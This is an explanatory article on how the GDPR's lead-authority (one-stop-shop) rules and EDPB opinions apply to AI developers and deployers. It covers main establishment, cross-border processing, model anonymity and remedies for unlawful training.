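# The GDPR's lead-authority rule as a way to supervise AI developers

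## What a lead authority is and why the GDPR has one

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main European law on the handling of information about people. It has applied since May 2018 and covers the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. National regulators enforce it. When a company handles such information across borders, one of these regulators, called the lead authority, runs the case. Which regulator leads depends on where the company's offices in the EU are, and for many of the largest AI developers it is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The EU's legislators adopted this arrangement, known as the one-stop-shop, six years before ChatGPT appeared, and it now applies to companies that offer their AI models in many countries.

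### Personal data, controllers and AI models

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a location record, an online identifier or somebody's opinion of a colleague. The word "identifiable" makes this definition broad. The book chapter *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025) illustrates this with the *Breyer* case, which concerned the changing IP addresses that a website operator had logged. The operator could not link the addresses to names on its own, but German law gave it a way to do so through the internet provider, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack, so the EU's Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data. The general test is whether anyone has a means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If nobody does, the information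 is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

Most of the duties in the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it. A company that only carries out a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. Which role a company has depends on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls it.

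AI developers come under these rules at several stages of their work, because each stage can involve personal data. The Irish law firm Philip Lee, drawing on a report by European regulators' ChatGPT taskforce, lists five stages: collecting training data, filtering it, training the model, handling prompts and outputs, and training again on the prompts.

Training sets are the clearest case of AI developers handling personal data, because developers scrape news sites, forums, blogs and public registers, which contain a lot of information about people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, here "the Board"), in which the national regulators sit, addressed this practice in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still open to public consultation, generally treat the AI developer as the controller when it hires another firm to scrape on its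 instructions. If the developer instead takes over a dataset that another company has already scraped, each company is normally responsible for its own part of the processing. The GDPR still covers personal data that is mixed with other material. The Board acknowledges that a developer may struggle to determine whose data it has collected, but still holds it accountable.

Prompts and outputs add more personal data. Users write about their health, families and employers. A chatbot asked about a named person can give true or made-up answers, and even a false statement is personal data if the person is identifiable.

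It is harder to decide whether the trained model itself contains personal data, because it is a very large collection of numbers with no list of names. Ireland's regulator put this question to the Board in September 2024, noting that the national regulators had no common position. The Board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), finding that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that researchers have in some cases extracted it. A model trained on personal data therefore counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract the data of people in the training set and that ordinary queries would bring such data out, intentionally or not. Regulators have to judge this model by model. Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one that a developer has tuned on a person's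 recordings to imitate that person's voice.

If a model is not anonymous, even passing it to another company counts as processing personal data, as *AI Meets the GDPR* points out. If it is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover running it, though it does cover the prompts users type in. Either way, the developer remains answerable to regulators for the data collection and training that produced the model.

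Training a model abroad does not by itself exempt a developer from the GDPR. The regulation covers personal data processed in the context of an EU office's activities, even if the computers are in Iowa. It also covers companies with no EU office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the definition of personal data, on which all this depends, as part of a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. A draft of 20 February 2026 from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the new definition, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association (*EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The compromise text of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands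 the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and in June the GDPR part of the package was still before the Council.

### How Articles 55 and 56 divide the work

Each member state must have at least one supervisory authority, the GDPR's term for a national data protection regulator, and must keep it independent of the government. These authorities can demand information, enter premises, and order a company to change or stop its processing or to erase data. The most serious infringements carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Data Protection Authority & you*, the European Data Protection Board's guide for small businesses. For a large company, the percentage sets the maximum. The Board issues guidance and opinions and settles disputes between the authorities, but it does not investigate companies.

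The basic rule, in Article 55, is that each supervisory authority exercises its powers on the territory of its own member state. That would be enough if every company had all its offices and customers in one country.

Under Article 56, the supervisory authority of a company's main establishment acts as lead authority for cross-border processing. The main establishment is, roughly, the EU office that makes the decisions about the processing and can have them carried out. If the company has only one establishment in the EU, the authority of that country leads. The lead authority is the company's "sole interlocutor" for the processing in question, so the company deals only with that authority, which talks to the others.

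The other authorities can remain involved as concerned authorities. An authority qualifies if the company has an establishment in its country, if the processing substantially affects people living there or is likely to, or if it has received even one complaint. For a chatbot with users across Europe, nearly every authority could qualify.

The rule also has an exception for local cases. If a complaint relates only to an establishment in one country, or substantially affects people only there, that country's authority may handle it. It must first inform the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023) give the example of a marketing company with its main establishment in Paris that launches a product affecting only people in Portugal. The French and Portuguese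 authorities might well agree that the Portuguese authority should handle that case. A general-purpose chatbot will seldom fit the exception, because its developer usually releases the same product in many countries at once.

Article 56 does not apply to public bodies. If a city council puts a chatbot on its website, the authority in the council's own country supervises the council's processing, even if the chatbot developer's lead authority is in another country.

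### When processing is cross-border

Everything in Article 56 depends on the processing being cross-border, and Article 4(23) defines that in two ways:

- The company has establishments in more than one member state, and the processing takes place in the context of the activities of establishments in more than one of them.
- The processing takes place in the context of a single establishment in the EU, but it substantially affects people in more than one member state, or is likely to.

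The Board gives the example of a company with offices in France and Romania. Processing tied to the work of both offices meets the first definition. Processing tied only to the French office meets the second if it substantially affects people in both countries.

The first definition does not require anyone to show that the processing affects people. A developer with staff in Dublin, Paris and Munich, all working on a product that processes personal data, probably meets it. A developer whose only EU office is in Dublin can qualify only under the second definition, which depends on what "substantially affects" means.

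The GDPR does not define a substantial effect. The Board reads the term to require an effect that is more likely than not. On its reading, processing that involves millions of people in twenty countries is not cross-border in this second sense if it has little consequence for any of them. The authorities decide case by case, considering factors such as distress, financial loss, discrimination, damage to reputation, unexpected consequences, the use of sensitive data or children's data, and the range of personal data involved. A company that scrapes much of the public web and then answers questions about named people would have trouble arguing that none of these factors applies to it.

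Both definitions apply only to developers with an establishment in the EU. A developer without one has no lead authority and must deal with the supervisory authority of every country where it is active.

### Three ways to divide supervision

Any union of states has to decide who supervises companies that operate in all of them, and the GDPR's one-stop-shop is one answer. Suppose a developer has its only European office in Dublin and users in every member state, and a teacher in Warsaw complains that the developer's chatbot has invented a criminal record for her.

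The first possibility is to let the authority in the company's home country, Ireland, investigate and make a decision that holds everywhere. The company would face only one set of proceedings, but the teacher would depend on a regulator that follows procedural rules she does not know, in a country where she has no vote.

Supervision could instead depend on where the affected people live. The Polish authority would then handle the complaint itself, in Polish, and order the company to fix the problem in Poland. The authorities of all the other countries could independently do the same. People would have a regulator close by, but the company might receive two dozen orders about the same model, some of them incompatible. The GDPR in effect works this way for companies with no office in the EU.

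Or the member states could hand the case to a central body, which would decide once for the whole union and belong to no single country. But it would need its own staff and legal powers, and it would be further from the teacher than Warsaw is. The EU has taken this route for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's AI Office supervises under a different law, the AI Act.

The one-stop-shop is based on the first of these, home-country supervision, but gives the other countries a share in it. The teacher can complain in Warsaw. The Irish authority leads, but it must show the concerned authorities a draft of its decision. If it does not accept their objections, the Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. In urgent cases, a concerned authority can also take temporary measures in its own country for up to three months. The recitals, the numbered reasons at the start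 of the GDPR, describe the outcome as a decision that the lead and concerned authorities agree jointly.

### The original case for the design

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into its own national law. In the GDPR's recitals, the European Union kept the directive's principles but said that protection differed from country to country, that companies faced legal uncertainty, and that the differences could distort competition and hold up the flow of data within the single market. A common text would remove only part of the problem, because two dozen authorities could still apply it differently to the same company, and the one-stop-shop was meant to prevent that.

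The argument for having a lead authority rests on four premises that can be drawn from the recitals and the Board's guidance, though nobody seems to have set it out as a formal proof. Applying the rule to AI developers tests each premise.

1. One contact lowers cost. The Board's guide for small businesses gives the reduction of administrative burden as the purpose of the mechanism. A company that has worked out which authority leads needs to communicate only with that one. The benefit is supposed to reach small firms as well as multinationals, for instance an online shop that sells clothes in several countries.

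2. One decision gives consistency. The company must carry out the lead authority's decision in all its EU establishments, so the same processing should not be lawful in one country and forbidden in the next. People in every member state are supposed to get the same level of protection out of this, and companies the same conditions of competition.

3. The home regulator is closest to those who decide. The rule for finding the main establishment points to the office where managers settle why and how to process data. The authority of that country can enter the building, demand the documents and enforce an order against a company on its own territory. An authority elsewhere would have to ask it for help with each of these steps.

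4. The other authorities can correct the lead. The Board explains the role of the concerned authority in just these terms: the lead-authority model should not stop other authorities from having a say when the processing substantially affects people in their countries.

The first three premises are reasons for having a single lead authority and for placing it in the company's home country. The fourth is meant to make the arrangement acceptable to the other countries. It matters more than its place in the list suggests, because consistency spreads errors as well as sound decisions. If the lead authority misjudges a case, or never opens one, and the other authorities cannot correct this, the result holds for people in every member state.

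## Which office counts as the main establishment

One argument for the one-stop-shop is that the home regulator is closest to the people who decide how a company uses personal data. For a company run from California, this is true only if some of those people work in Europe. Article 4(16)(a) of the GDPR defines a controller's main establishment partly by where it makes these decisions. Regulators and companies have disagreed about how much the article requires since the GDPR began to apply.

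### The definition

The definition covers controllers with establishments in more than one member state. An establishment is any stable arrangement through which the company actually carries on an activity, whether a branch or a separately incorporated subsidiary. The main establishment is the company's "place of central administration in the Union", unless another of its EU offices decides on the purposes and means of the processing and can have those decisions carried out, in which case that office is the main establishment.

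"Purposes and means" is the legal phrase for why and how a company processes data. For a language model, the purpose might be to train a system that answers questions. Decisions about the means would include which websites to scrape, whether to add users' conversations, and how long to keep the dataset.

A European company's main establishment is seldom hard to identify. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines on lead authorities, a food retailer with shops in several countries makes all its decisions about customer data at its headquarters in Rotterdam, so the Dutch authority leads. The GDPR's wording is less clear for a company whose EU offices make none of these decisions. On a loose reading, its European headquarters is the main establishment because no other EU office makes the decisions. On a strict reading, the headquarters qualifies only if it makes the decisions, so a company that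 makes them all in California has no main establishment in the EU.

### The Google case of 2019

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb complained to the French supervisory authority, the CNIL, that people had to accept Google's privacy policy to use an Android phone. Three days later La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained about Google's advertising. Together the two groups complained on behalf of 9,974 people. On 1 June the CNIL sent both complaints to the other authorities so that they could work out which of them, if any, should lead.

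Google argued that the case belonged in Dublin. According to the CNIL's *Délibération n°SAN-2019-001 du 21 janvier 2019* (2019), the company pointed out that Google Ireland Limited had been its European headquarters since 2003 and employed more than 3,600 people. The Irish company concluded all the advertising contracts with EU customers, ran functions such as accounting, tax and internal audit, and had a team for privacy requests. Google also argued that legislators would have said so if they had wanted the main establishment to be the place where a company decides on its processing.

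The CNIL replied that all this showed Google Ireland took part in the business, but not that it had power over the data of people who created an account while setting up an Android phone. Other evidence suggested that decisions about this data were made in the United States. Google's privacy policy did not present the Irish company as the one making them, the Irish company had not appointed a data protection officer, and the US parent, Google LLC, alone developed Android. Google had also told the Irish regulator in December 2018 that it was still transferring responsibility for some European data to Dublin. The Irish regulator itself had stated in the *Irish Times* in August 2018 that it was not Google's lead authority and that Google answered to all the European authorities.

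The CNIL fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019. The Irish company took on its new responsibilities the next day.

Google appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, and asked it to seek a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice on whether a company from outside the EU can have a main establishment in a member state if it takes the decisions on processing in its home country. The Council of State (2020) declined to do so and upheld the fine. It found that Google Ireland neither managed Google's other European subsidiaries, as a central administration would, nor decided on the purposes and means of the processing. Since Google Ireland did neither, the judges did not have to settle the harder case of a company that has a real European head office but leaves the decisions about data to its parent, as an AI developer easily could.

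### The Board's answer in 2024

In October 2023 the CNIL asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a company's European head office counts as its main establishment when decisions about data processing are made elsewhere. Four months later, the Board answered in *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) that the office counts only if it decides on the purposes and means of the processing and can make the rest of the company carry out those decisions. If the company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment for that processing and the one-stop-shop does not apply. Each supervisory authority can then act in its own country.

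The Board gave several reasons for the strict reading. The exception in Article 4(16)(a) refers to decisions in "another" establishment, which implies that the central administration ordinarily takes them. Recital 36 requires the "effective and real exercise of management activities" that determine the main decisions. The rule's purpose also supports this reading, because a lead authority should be able to question the office that can change the processing and, if necessary, give it orders.

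The drafting history is probably the Board's best argument. The European Commission's original proposal included a fallback that gave a main establishment even to companies that take no decisions in the EU, but the legislators deleted it without replacing it. The member states' governments later added the phrase about central administration as a clearer criterion for finding the office that makes the decisions, although several of them had preferred simply to use the place of incorporation. The wording alone would be weaker evidence, because a rule can be based on the assumption that companies usually make decisions at their headquarters without requiring them to do so.

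The authorities have reason to follow the opinion, because the Board can adopt a binding decision if one of them does not. The opinion is not a court judgment, though, and the Court of Justice could still read the article differently.

The 2024 opinion also undercuts advice the Board gave less than a year earlier. In its March 2023 guidelines, the Board conceded that the GDPR has no solution for a company that makes all its decisions outside the EU. It told such a company to designate as its main establishment an EU office with the authority to implement decisions and enough assets to take liability for the processing. The opinion requires the office to make the decisions as well. It does not expressly withdraw the earlier advice, but a company that relied on that advice now would have a weak case.

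### Who has to prove it, and with what

A company identifies its own main establishment, but the authorities can dispute its choice and the burden of proof is on the company. The guidelines list the facts that matter:

- where someone gives final sign-off to decisions on the processing
- where the company makes the business decisions that involve it
- where the power to carry out those decisions really lies
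- where the director responsible for the processing works
- where the company is registered, if it is registered in only one country

The opinion also lists as evidence the privacy policy and the records of processing that the GDPR requires companies to keep. A company's own statement about which office is its main establishment is not enough by itself. Under Recital 36, the location of computers and other technical equipment is not a deciding factor either.

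The authorities start with the regional headquarters, if there is one, and check whether it makes the decisions about the processing in question. They agree among themselves how closely to examine this. They can demand documents from the office or ask the authority in its country for help. Whichever authority gathers the evidence shares its conclusion with the others. If the authorities reject the company's claim and find no other main establishment, they tell the company that the one-stop-shop does not apply. If they cannot agree, they can take the matter to the Board.

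*Stricter Rules for the GDPR's One-Stop-Shop?*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, advises companies to prepare a written assessment in advance and keep it up to date. For an AI developer, the quality of that evidence could matter a lot. Suppose researchers in San Francisco choose the training data and a director in Dublin signs an approval form. The director has given final sign-off, which is on the Board's list. But if the researchers would go ahead whatever the director said, it is hard to call this an effective and real exercise of management. An email in which the director rejected a dataset, with proof that the researchers then left it out, would be much better evidence than signed forms.

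### Why the test applies to each kind of processing

A company's main establishment can differ from one activity to another. The EDPB tells authorities to identify the processing at issue first, then the controller and its relevant offices, and then the main establishment.

The guidelines give the example of a bank that runs its banking business from Frankfurt and its insurance business from Vienna. If the Vienna office decides how all insurance data is processed across the EEA, and has the power to implement those decisions, the Austrian authority leads on insurance. The authority of Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, leads on banking. Each authority leads regardless of where the clients live.

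Similarly, one group of people may decide what goes into a model's training set while another decides how long to store a chatbot's conversations and what to tell its users. Training the model and running the chatbot also overlap, because many developers train on what users type. Whether to do that looks like a decision about training, but a company could present it as part of running the service, and neither the guidelines nor the opinion covers this point.

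Responsibility for training data can be finely divided, as it is for Grok, a family of models made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into Grok's training that covered only a subset of the training data, the public posts of European users on the social network X. X's Irish company controlled that data. In a privacy notice that took effect two weeks later, xAI (2025) named its US company as the controller of Europeans' data, including for training, and listed adults' public posts on X among the training data. Being the lead authority for X's Irish company therefore does not by itself make the Irish regulator the lead for everything xAI does to train Grok.

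### Companies with only one EU office

As the texts are worded, the decision-making test does not apply to a company with a single establishment in the EU. Article 56 gives the lead to the authority of the main establishment "or of the single establishment", and the definition in Article 4(16)(a) covers only controllers with establishments in more than one member state. The EDPB expressly left single establishments outside its opinion. In an annex to its guidelines, it calls a company's only office the main establishment "by logic", without considering what that office decides.

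Such a company must still have a real office, not just a legal representative. Its processing must also be cross-border, which requires a link to the office's activities and a substantial effect in several countries. An office can supply that link even if it makes no decisions about the processing. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google's search engine processed data in the context of the activities of a Spanish subsidiary that sold advertising space.

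A US laboratory that makes every decision in San Francisco can have an Irish lead authority for its training as long as Dublin is its only EU office. If it opens a branch in Munich, it has establishments in two member states, so the definition of main establishment applies to it. It then loses its lead authority for any processing it still decides on in San Francisco, provided that processing is tied to the work of both offices.

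The Board's reasoning is hard to reconcile with exempting single establishments from the test. A Dublin sales office is no more involved in the decisions because it is the company's only office in Europe. A court that gave priority to the rule's purpose might want to extend the test to single establishments, but it would have to explain why Article 56 mentions them separately. The question matters less for developers that already have more than one establishment in Europe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, lists companies in Ireland, France and Germany in one of its privacy notices.

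### One laboratory, three arrangements

Suppose a US laboratory has offices in Dublin and Paris. It trains a model on scraped web pages, which include data about people all over Europe, and offers a chatbot in every member state. Both offices work on the training and the chatbot, and whichever office makes the decisions also has the power to have them carried out.

| Who decides | Who leads on training | Who leads on the European chatbot |
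|---|---|---|
| The US parent on training, Dublin on the chatbot | Nobody; each authority acts in its own country | Ireland |
| Dublin on both | Ireland | Ireland |
| Paris on training, Dublin on the chatbot | France | Ireland |

If the US parent decides on training, the Polish authority can investigate whether the laboratory lawfully scraped data about people in Poland without submitting a draft decision to the Irish authority. The Italian and Spanish authorities can also open their own cases. The Irish authority still leads on complaints about how long the chatbot stores conversations. The teacher in Warsaw, about whom the chatbot invented a criminal record, may have a complaint about the training data or about the service's lack of a working procedure for correcting false answers. She cannot know which, and the Polish authority may have to investigate before it knows whether it can act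 alone. If the laboratory closed its Paris office, the Irish authority would lead on training too, because the Dublin office would be the laboratory's single establishment in the EU.

Having the Dublin office decide everything is the simplest arrangement for the company but the hardest to prove. Developers don't usually train a separate model for Europe, so an office with full control over the training data would control its parent company's main product. It is more believable that the office decides only whether, and on what terms, data about Europeans may go into the training set. That might be enough to make it the main establishment, since those are decisions on the purposes and means of processing Europeans' data. The parent would have to accept a refusal, even one that made the model worse or delayed its release.

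With the Paris office in charge of training, the laboratory has two lead authorities, like the bank with offices in Frankfurt and Vienna. Each is a concerned authority in the other's cases. If the laboratory trains on users' conversations, the French authority would probably lead on whether it may do so, while the Irish authority would lead on how the chatbot collected those same conversations.

### How strict should the test be?

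Technology companies have objected that narrowing the one-stop-shop breaks up supervision. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE made this argument in *Pursuing more harmonised and consistent GDPR enforcement* (2022), more than a year before the Board's opinion on central administration. The paper responded to draft guidelines on two related questions. One draft barred companies that jointly control some processing from choosing a common main establishment, a rule the Board later adopted. The other would have made some companies report a data breach to every authority concerned, when they had little time to spare.

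DIGITALEUROPE predicted "increased fragmentation and conflicting decisions" and higher compliance costs. It also argued that a company knows best where it makes its decisions. The same objections apply more strongly to the 2024 opinion, because a company that loses its lead authority for training may face two dozen investigations of the same dataset. The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that the one-stop-shop would become harder to use for some companies and close to impossible for others. The firm also saw a contest between regulators, since the CNIL had asked for the opinion and the Irish authority was the most likely to lose cases.

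The argument against a loose test is that it invites forum shopping. If a headquarters counted as the main establishment even when it made no decisions about the data, a company could choose its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. It might choose a lenient authority, or one too overloaded to reach its case, and people in every other country would have to accept that choice. The EDPB holds that the GDPR does not permit forum shopping, and cites Recital 36, which calls for objective criteria.

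The Board's legal argument is stronger. A company can still have a single regulator if it moves the decisions to Europe, which is a fair requirement. The strict test makes forum shopping harder but still possible, since the company can choose which country to move them to. The Google case also suggests that supervision can work without a lead authority, since the CNIL fined Google €50 million less than eight months after the first complaint.

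A more troubling objection is that the strict test may leave nobody responsible. If a laboratory makes its training decisions in San Francisco, every authority can investigate, but none is required to go first, and none can enter the office where the decisions are made. A small authority might reasonably wait for a bigger one, which could be busy with something else. Under the loose test, at least one named authority would have to deal with the complaints.

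### What is known about where developers decide

AI developers publish very little about where they make their training decisions, but their privacy notices do name controllers. Anthropic's notice on model training names its Irish company as the controller for people in the EEA, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers training, names its Irish company as the controller for the EEA and Switzerland. Since the GDPR defines a controller as whoever decides the purposes and means of processing, each company is in effect claiming that its Irish subsidiary decides why and how to train on Europeans' data.

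Neither notice explains how the subsidiary does this. Anthropic describes its data sources and training stages in some detail, but not who selects the datasets, who approves a training run or in which country those people work. These notices fix one weakness in Google's case, where the privacy policy did not identify the Irish company as the decision-maker. They do not address the CNIL's other point, that the US company alone developed the product. An authority that followed the CNIL's approach would ask which teams build the model and whether anyone in Dublin can overrule them.

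The regulators may know more than they have published. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* that it had been in talks with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority about AI agents, similar tools and the related model training. Under the Board's opinion, authorities share their findings on a company's main establishment with one another and inform the company, but they need not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether Ireland's lead over a developer's training rests on evidence or on a statement that no other regulator has challenged.

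## When training, release and use happen in different places

A company that trains a model, called its developer, has an Irish lead authority for training if its Dublin office actually decides how to use Europeans' data. Companies that then use the model in their own products or services, called deployers, have their own offices, customers and regulators.

Suppose an AI developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, its European main establishment in Dublin and a second EU office in Paris. It hires a firm to scrape the web, trains a large model in a data centre in Texas and sells access to the model. It also publishes a smaller model that anyone can download. A bank in Frankfurt, with branches in several EU countries, uses the large model to answer customers' questions and summarise loan applications.

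### When the GDPR applies

Article 3 determines which processing the GDPR covers. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019), the test applies to each activity separately, so a company may have to follow the GDPR for only some of its processing.

As in *Google Spain*, an EU office can bring processing under the GDPR even if the office takes no part in it. The Board gives the example of a Chinese shopping site that handles all its data in China but has an office in Berlin to run its European marketing. The marketing helps make the site profitable, so the processing for EU sales is "inextricably linked" to the Berlin office and the GDPR applies. A remote connection between an office's work and the processing is not enough. For an online business, a single employee with a stable role in the EU can be enough, provided the processing relates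 to that person's work.

By the same reasoning, a sales team in Munich probably brings the running of a chatbot under the GDPR. Training is less directly connected to the team's work, since a developer could argue that it would have trained the same model without any German customers. But the Munich team sells the trained model, and its sales help pay for the training, so the link looks close enough.

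The GDPR can apply to a developer with no EU office if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors them. HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019) points out that this covers only intentional targeting. A chatbot marketed to Europeans clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that scraping does, because a program that copies most of the web collects Europeans' data along with everyone else's. A regulator would probably have to show that the developer collected the data for a service it meant to offer in Europe.

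### Who is responsible at each stage

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB divides a model's life into a development phase, which includes data collection and training, and a deployment phase, which covers all later use. Each phase can involve several kinds of processing, with different controllers one after another or several acting jointly. For the laboratory and the bank, the allocation would look roughly like this:

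| Stage | Controller | Why the GDPR applies | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and training | The laboratory's Irish company | Link to its EU offices | Ireland |
| The laboratory's own chatbot | The laboratory's Irish company | Link to its EU offices | Ireland |
| Fine-tuning the model on the bank's letters | The bank | Link to its EU offices | Hesse |
| Using the model in the bank | The bank | Link to its EU offices | Hesse |
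| Using the downloadable model | Each company that runs it | Its EU office, or its customers in the EU | Its own lead authority, if it has one |

The scraping firm is not a controller because it follows the laboratory's instructions. If the two companies chose the sources together, they would be joint controllers. The EDPB gives the example of two organisations that jointly decide to develop a model, where one scrapes the data and the other does the training. Both are responsible for the whole project. Since joint controllers cannot choose a common main establishment, the Dutch authority could become a second lead for the same dataset if the scraping firm were Dutch.

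Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. If the bank tunes the model on letters from its customers, it is the controller for that step, even if the work runs on the laboratory's computers. *AI Meets the GDPR* explains that a controller can leave practical matters such as hardware and security settings to someone else. But a company that decides which data or whose data to use, how long to keep it, or who receives it becomes a controller itself.

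The same distinction applies when the bank sends prompts to the large model. The laboratory normally answers them on the bank's behalf, as a processor. If an investigation involves both companies, Recital 36 of the GDPR gives the lead to the controller's authority, which here is the one in Hesse. But if the laboratory kept the prompts to train its next model, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would be the controller for that training. The Irish authority would then lead on it.

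If the bank had offices and customers only in Germany, its processing would not be cross-border, and only Hesse's data protection authority would supervise it.

### What the location of the servers changes

The data centre's location in Texas doesn't affect whether the GDPR applies or which authority leads. In the Board's guidelines on Article 3, a French company offers a car-sharing app only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and the GDPR still applies because the company handles the data in the context of its French office's activities. Similarly, the Finnish authority would not become the lead if the laboratory moved its servers to Finland.

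Location affects how easily a regulator can get evidence. The Irish authority can enter the Dublin office, but it would need Finnish help to inspect a data centre in Finland, and it has no power to enter one in Texas. It can order the Irish company to produce records wherever they are, but it then relies on the company to find and hand over all of them.

An authority can check a developer's documents more easily than it can test the model independently. The EDPB wants authorities to check whether the developer has recorded the web addresses of its sources, the measures it took to keep personal data out of the model, and who tested the model, when and how. It also tells them to consider both what users can obtain by asking questions and what somebody could extract with direct access to the model. An authority that cannot access the model's parameters has to rely on the developer's own tests,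 and the EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

### One model, many regulators

Every deployer that decides why and how to use the model is a controller with its own main establishment. If a French insurer and a Spanish airline used the same model as the Frankfurt bank, the French and Spanish authorities would lead on those companies' processing, and the Irish authority would still lead on the training. The number of lead authorities for a single model therefore grows with the number of business customers.

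This often works well, since a deployer's regulator is close to the decisions that affect people. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) describes a fine of nearly €500,000 that Hamburg's authority imposed on a financial company in 2025. The company had used algorithms to reject credit card applications without human oversight or an adequate explanation. A regulator can establish such a violation from how a company treats applicants, without knowing how the algorithm was built.

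The division works less well when the cause of an error lies in the training. Suppose the Frankfurt bank's assistant attributes an old bankruptcy to the wrong loan applicant because the model has confused two people with the same name. The applicant complains to the authority in Hesse, which can obtain the application, the prompt and the answer. But the laboratory holds the training data and test results, and the authority that can demand them is in Dublin, where nobody may have heard of the complaint. Customers of the French insurer might report similar errors to the CNIL, and each regulator would then see what looks like an isolated mistake.

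Hesse's data protection authority can protect the bank's customers by ordering the bank to correct the file, filter the answers or stop using the model. Only the Irish authority could order the model to be retrained, which would also protect the insurer's customers. Authorities can share information, but one of them first has to suspect that the cases are related.

In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB also divides the work between developers and deployers. For sensitive data such as health information, it expects developers to filter what they collect and test the model, and deployers to constantly monitor the model's answers and block any sensitive data that appears. Blocking is often the only quick remedy, because developers cannot easily delete one person's data from a trained model. But a deployer's block only covers its own product, so the data can still appear in other products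 that use the same model.

### When a model counts as anonymous

If the model is not anonymous, the Hesse authority may have grounds to examine the bank's use of the model itself, as well as the data that goes in and comes out.

The EDPB wants authorities to consider who can access a model when they apply the anonymity test in Opinion 28/2024. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods of attack. A filter on the answers may stop personal data from reaching ordinary users, but it does not protect against somebody who can inspect the model directly. The developer has to supply the evidence, and if its documents do not show that it took effective measures, the EDPB says an authority can conclude that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

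The EDPB's newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), complicates the question because it allows the same information to be anonymous for one company and personal for another, depending on each company's means of identifying people. The consultation was open until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The laboratory, which holds the model and the training data, may be able to connect an answer to a real person, while a bank that reaches the model only through a filtered interface may have no realistic way to do so. The model could then be personal data for the laboratory and anonymous for the bank. But if the bank is reasonably likely to pass the data to somebody who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the bank too.

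The draft also suggests testing whether an inference comes from one person's data by comparing what the system reveals with and without that person's records in its source data. If a chatbot can name the street where a teacher in Warsaw lives only when its training set includes pages about her, the information comes from her data. If it guesses her salary equally well with or without those pages, the guess comes from general knowledge about teachers, which does not count against anonymity.

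For a large language model, an exact comparison would require a second training run, which an authority seems very unlikely to order for a single complaint. The EDPB's preferred method, tracing how the system reached the inference, is also difficult with such models. Authorities will probably depend on attempts to extract data instead. The results of those attempts can go out of date, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

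Two authorities could therefore examine the same model and disagree. According to slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025), authorities must take "utmost account" of Opinion 28/2024, and a binding decision could follow. But the opinion calls for each case to be assessed separately, so both authorities could follow it and still reach different answers.

### What happens after unlawful training

When an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. The EDPB says the authority may order erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both if partial erasure is impossible. Any such order must be proportionate, and retraining may make erasing the model unnecessary.

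If a developer unlawfully collected personal data to train a model, the effect on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the developer keeps using it, authorities have to judge case by case whether that use is also unlawful. The unlawful collection matters most when the developer relies on legitimate interest, the GDPR ground that permits processing without consent unless the interests or rights of the people affected override the company's interest. Authorities count the unlawful collection against the developer when they weigh those interests.

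Another company that takes over such a model must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risk the new use creates for the people in the training data.

If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training does not make later use of it unlawful under the GDPR. Even then, the authority can take corrective measures over the original training, including, where proportionate, ordering the model's erasure.

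National law can add to these rules. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bans the use of data processed in breach of data protection law. An Italian bank could therefore face a stricter rule than a German bank using the same model.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would reduce the number of such cases by expressly allowing companies to rely on legitimate interest for AI training, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025).

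### The bank in Frankfurt

If the bank runs its own copy of the large model and that copy is not anonymous, the bank is processing data about people in the training set, most of whom have never been its customers. It needs its own legal ground for this and must check how the laboratory obtained the data.

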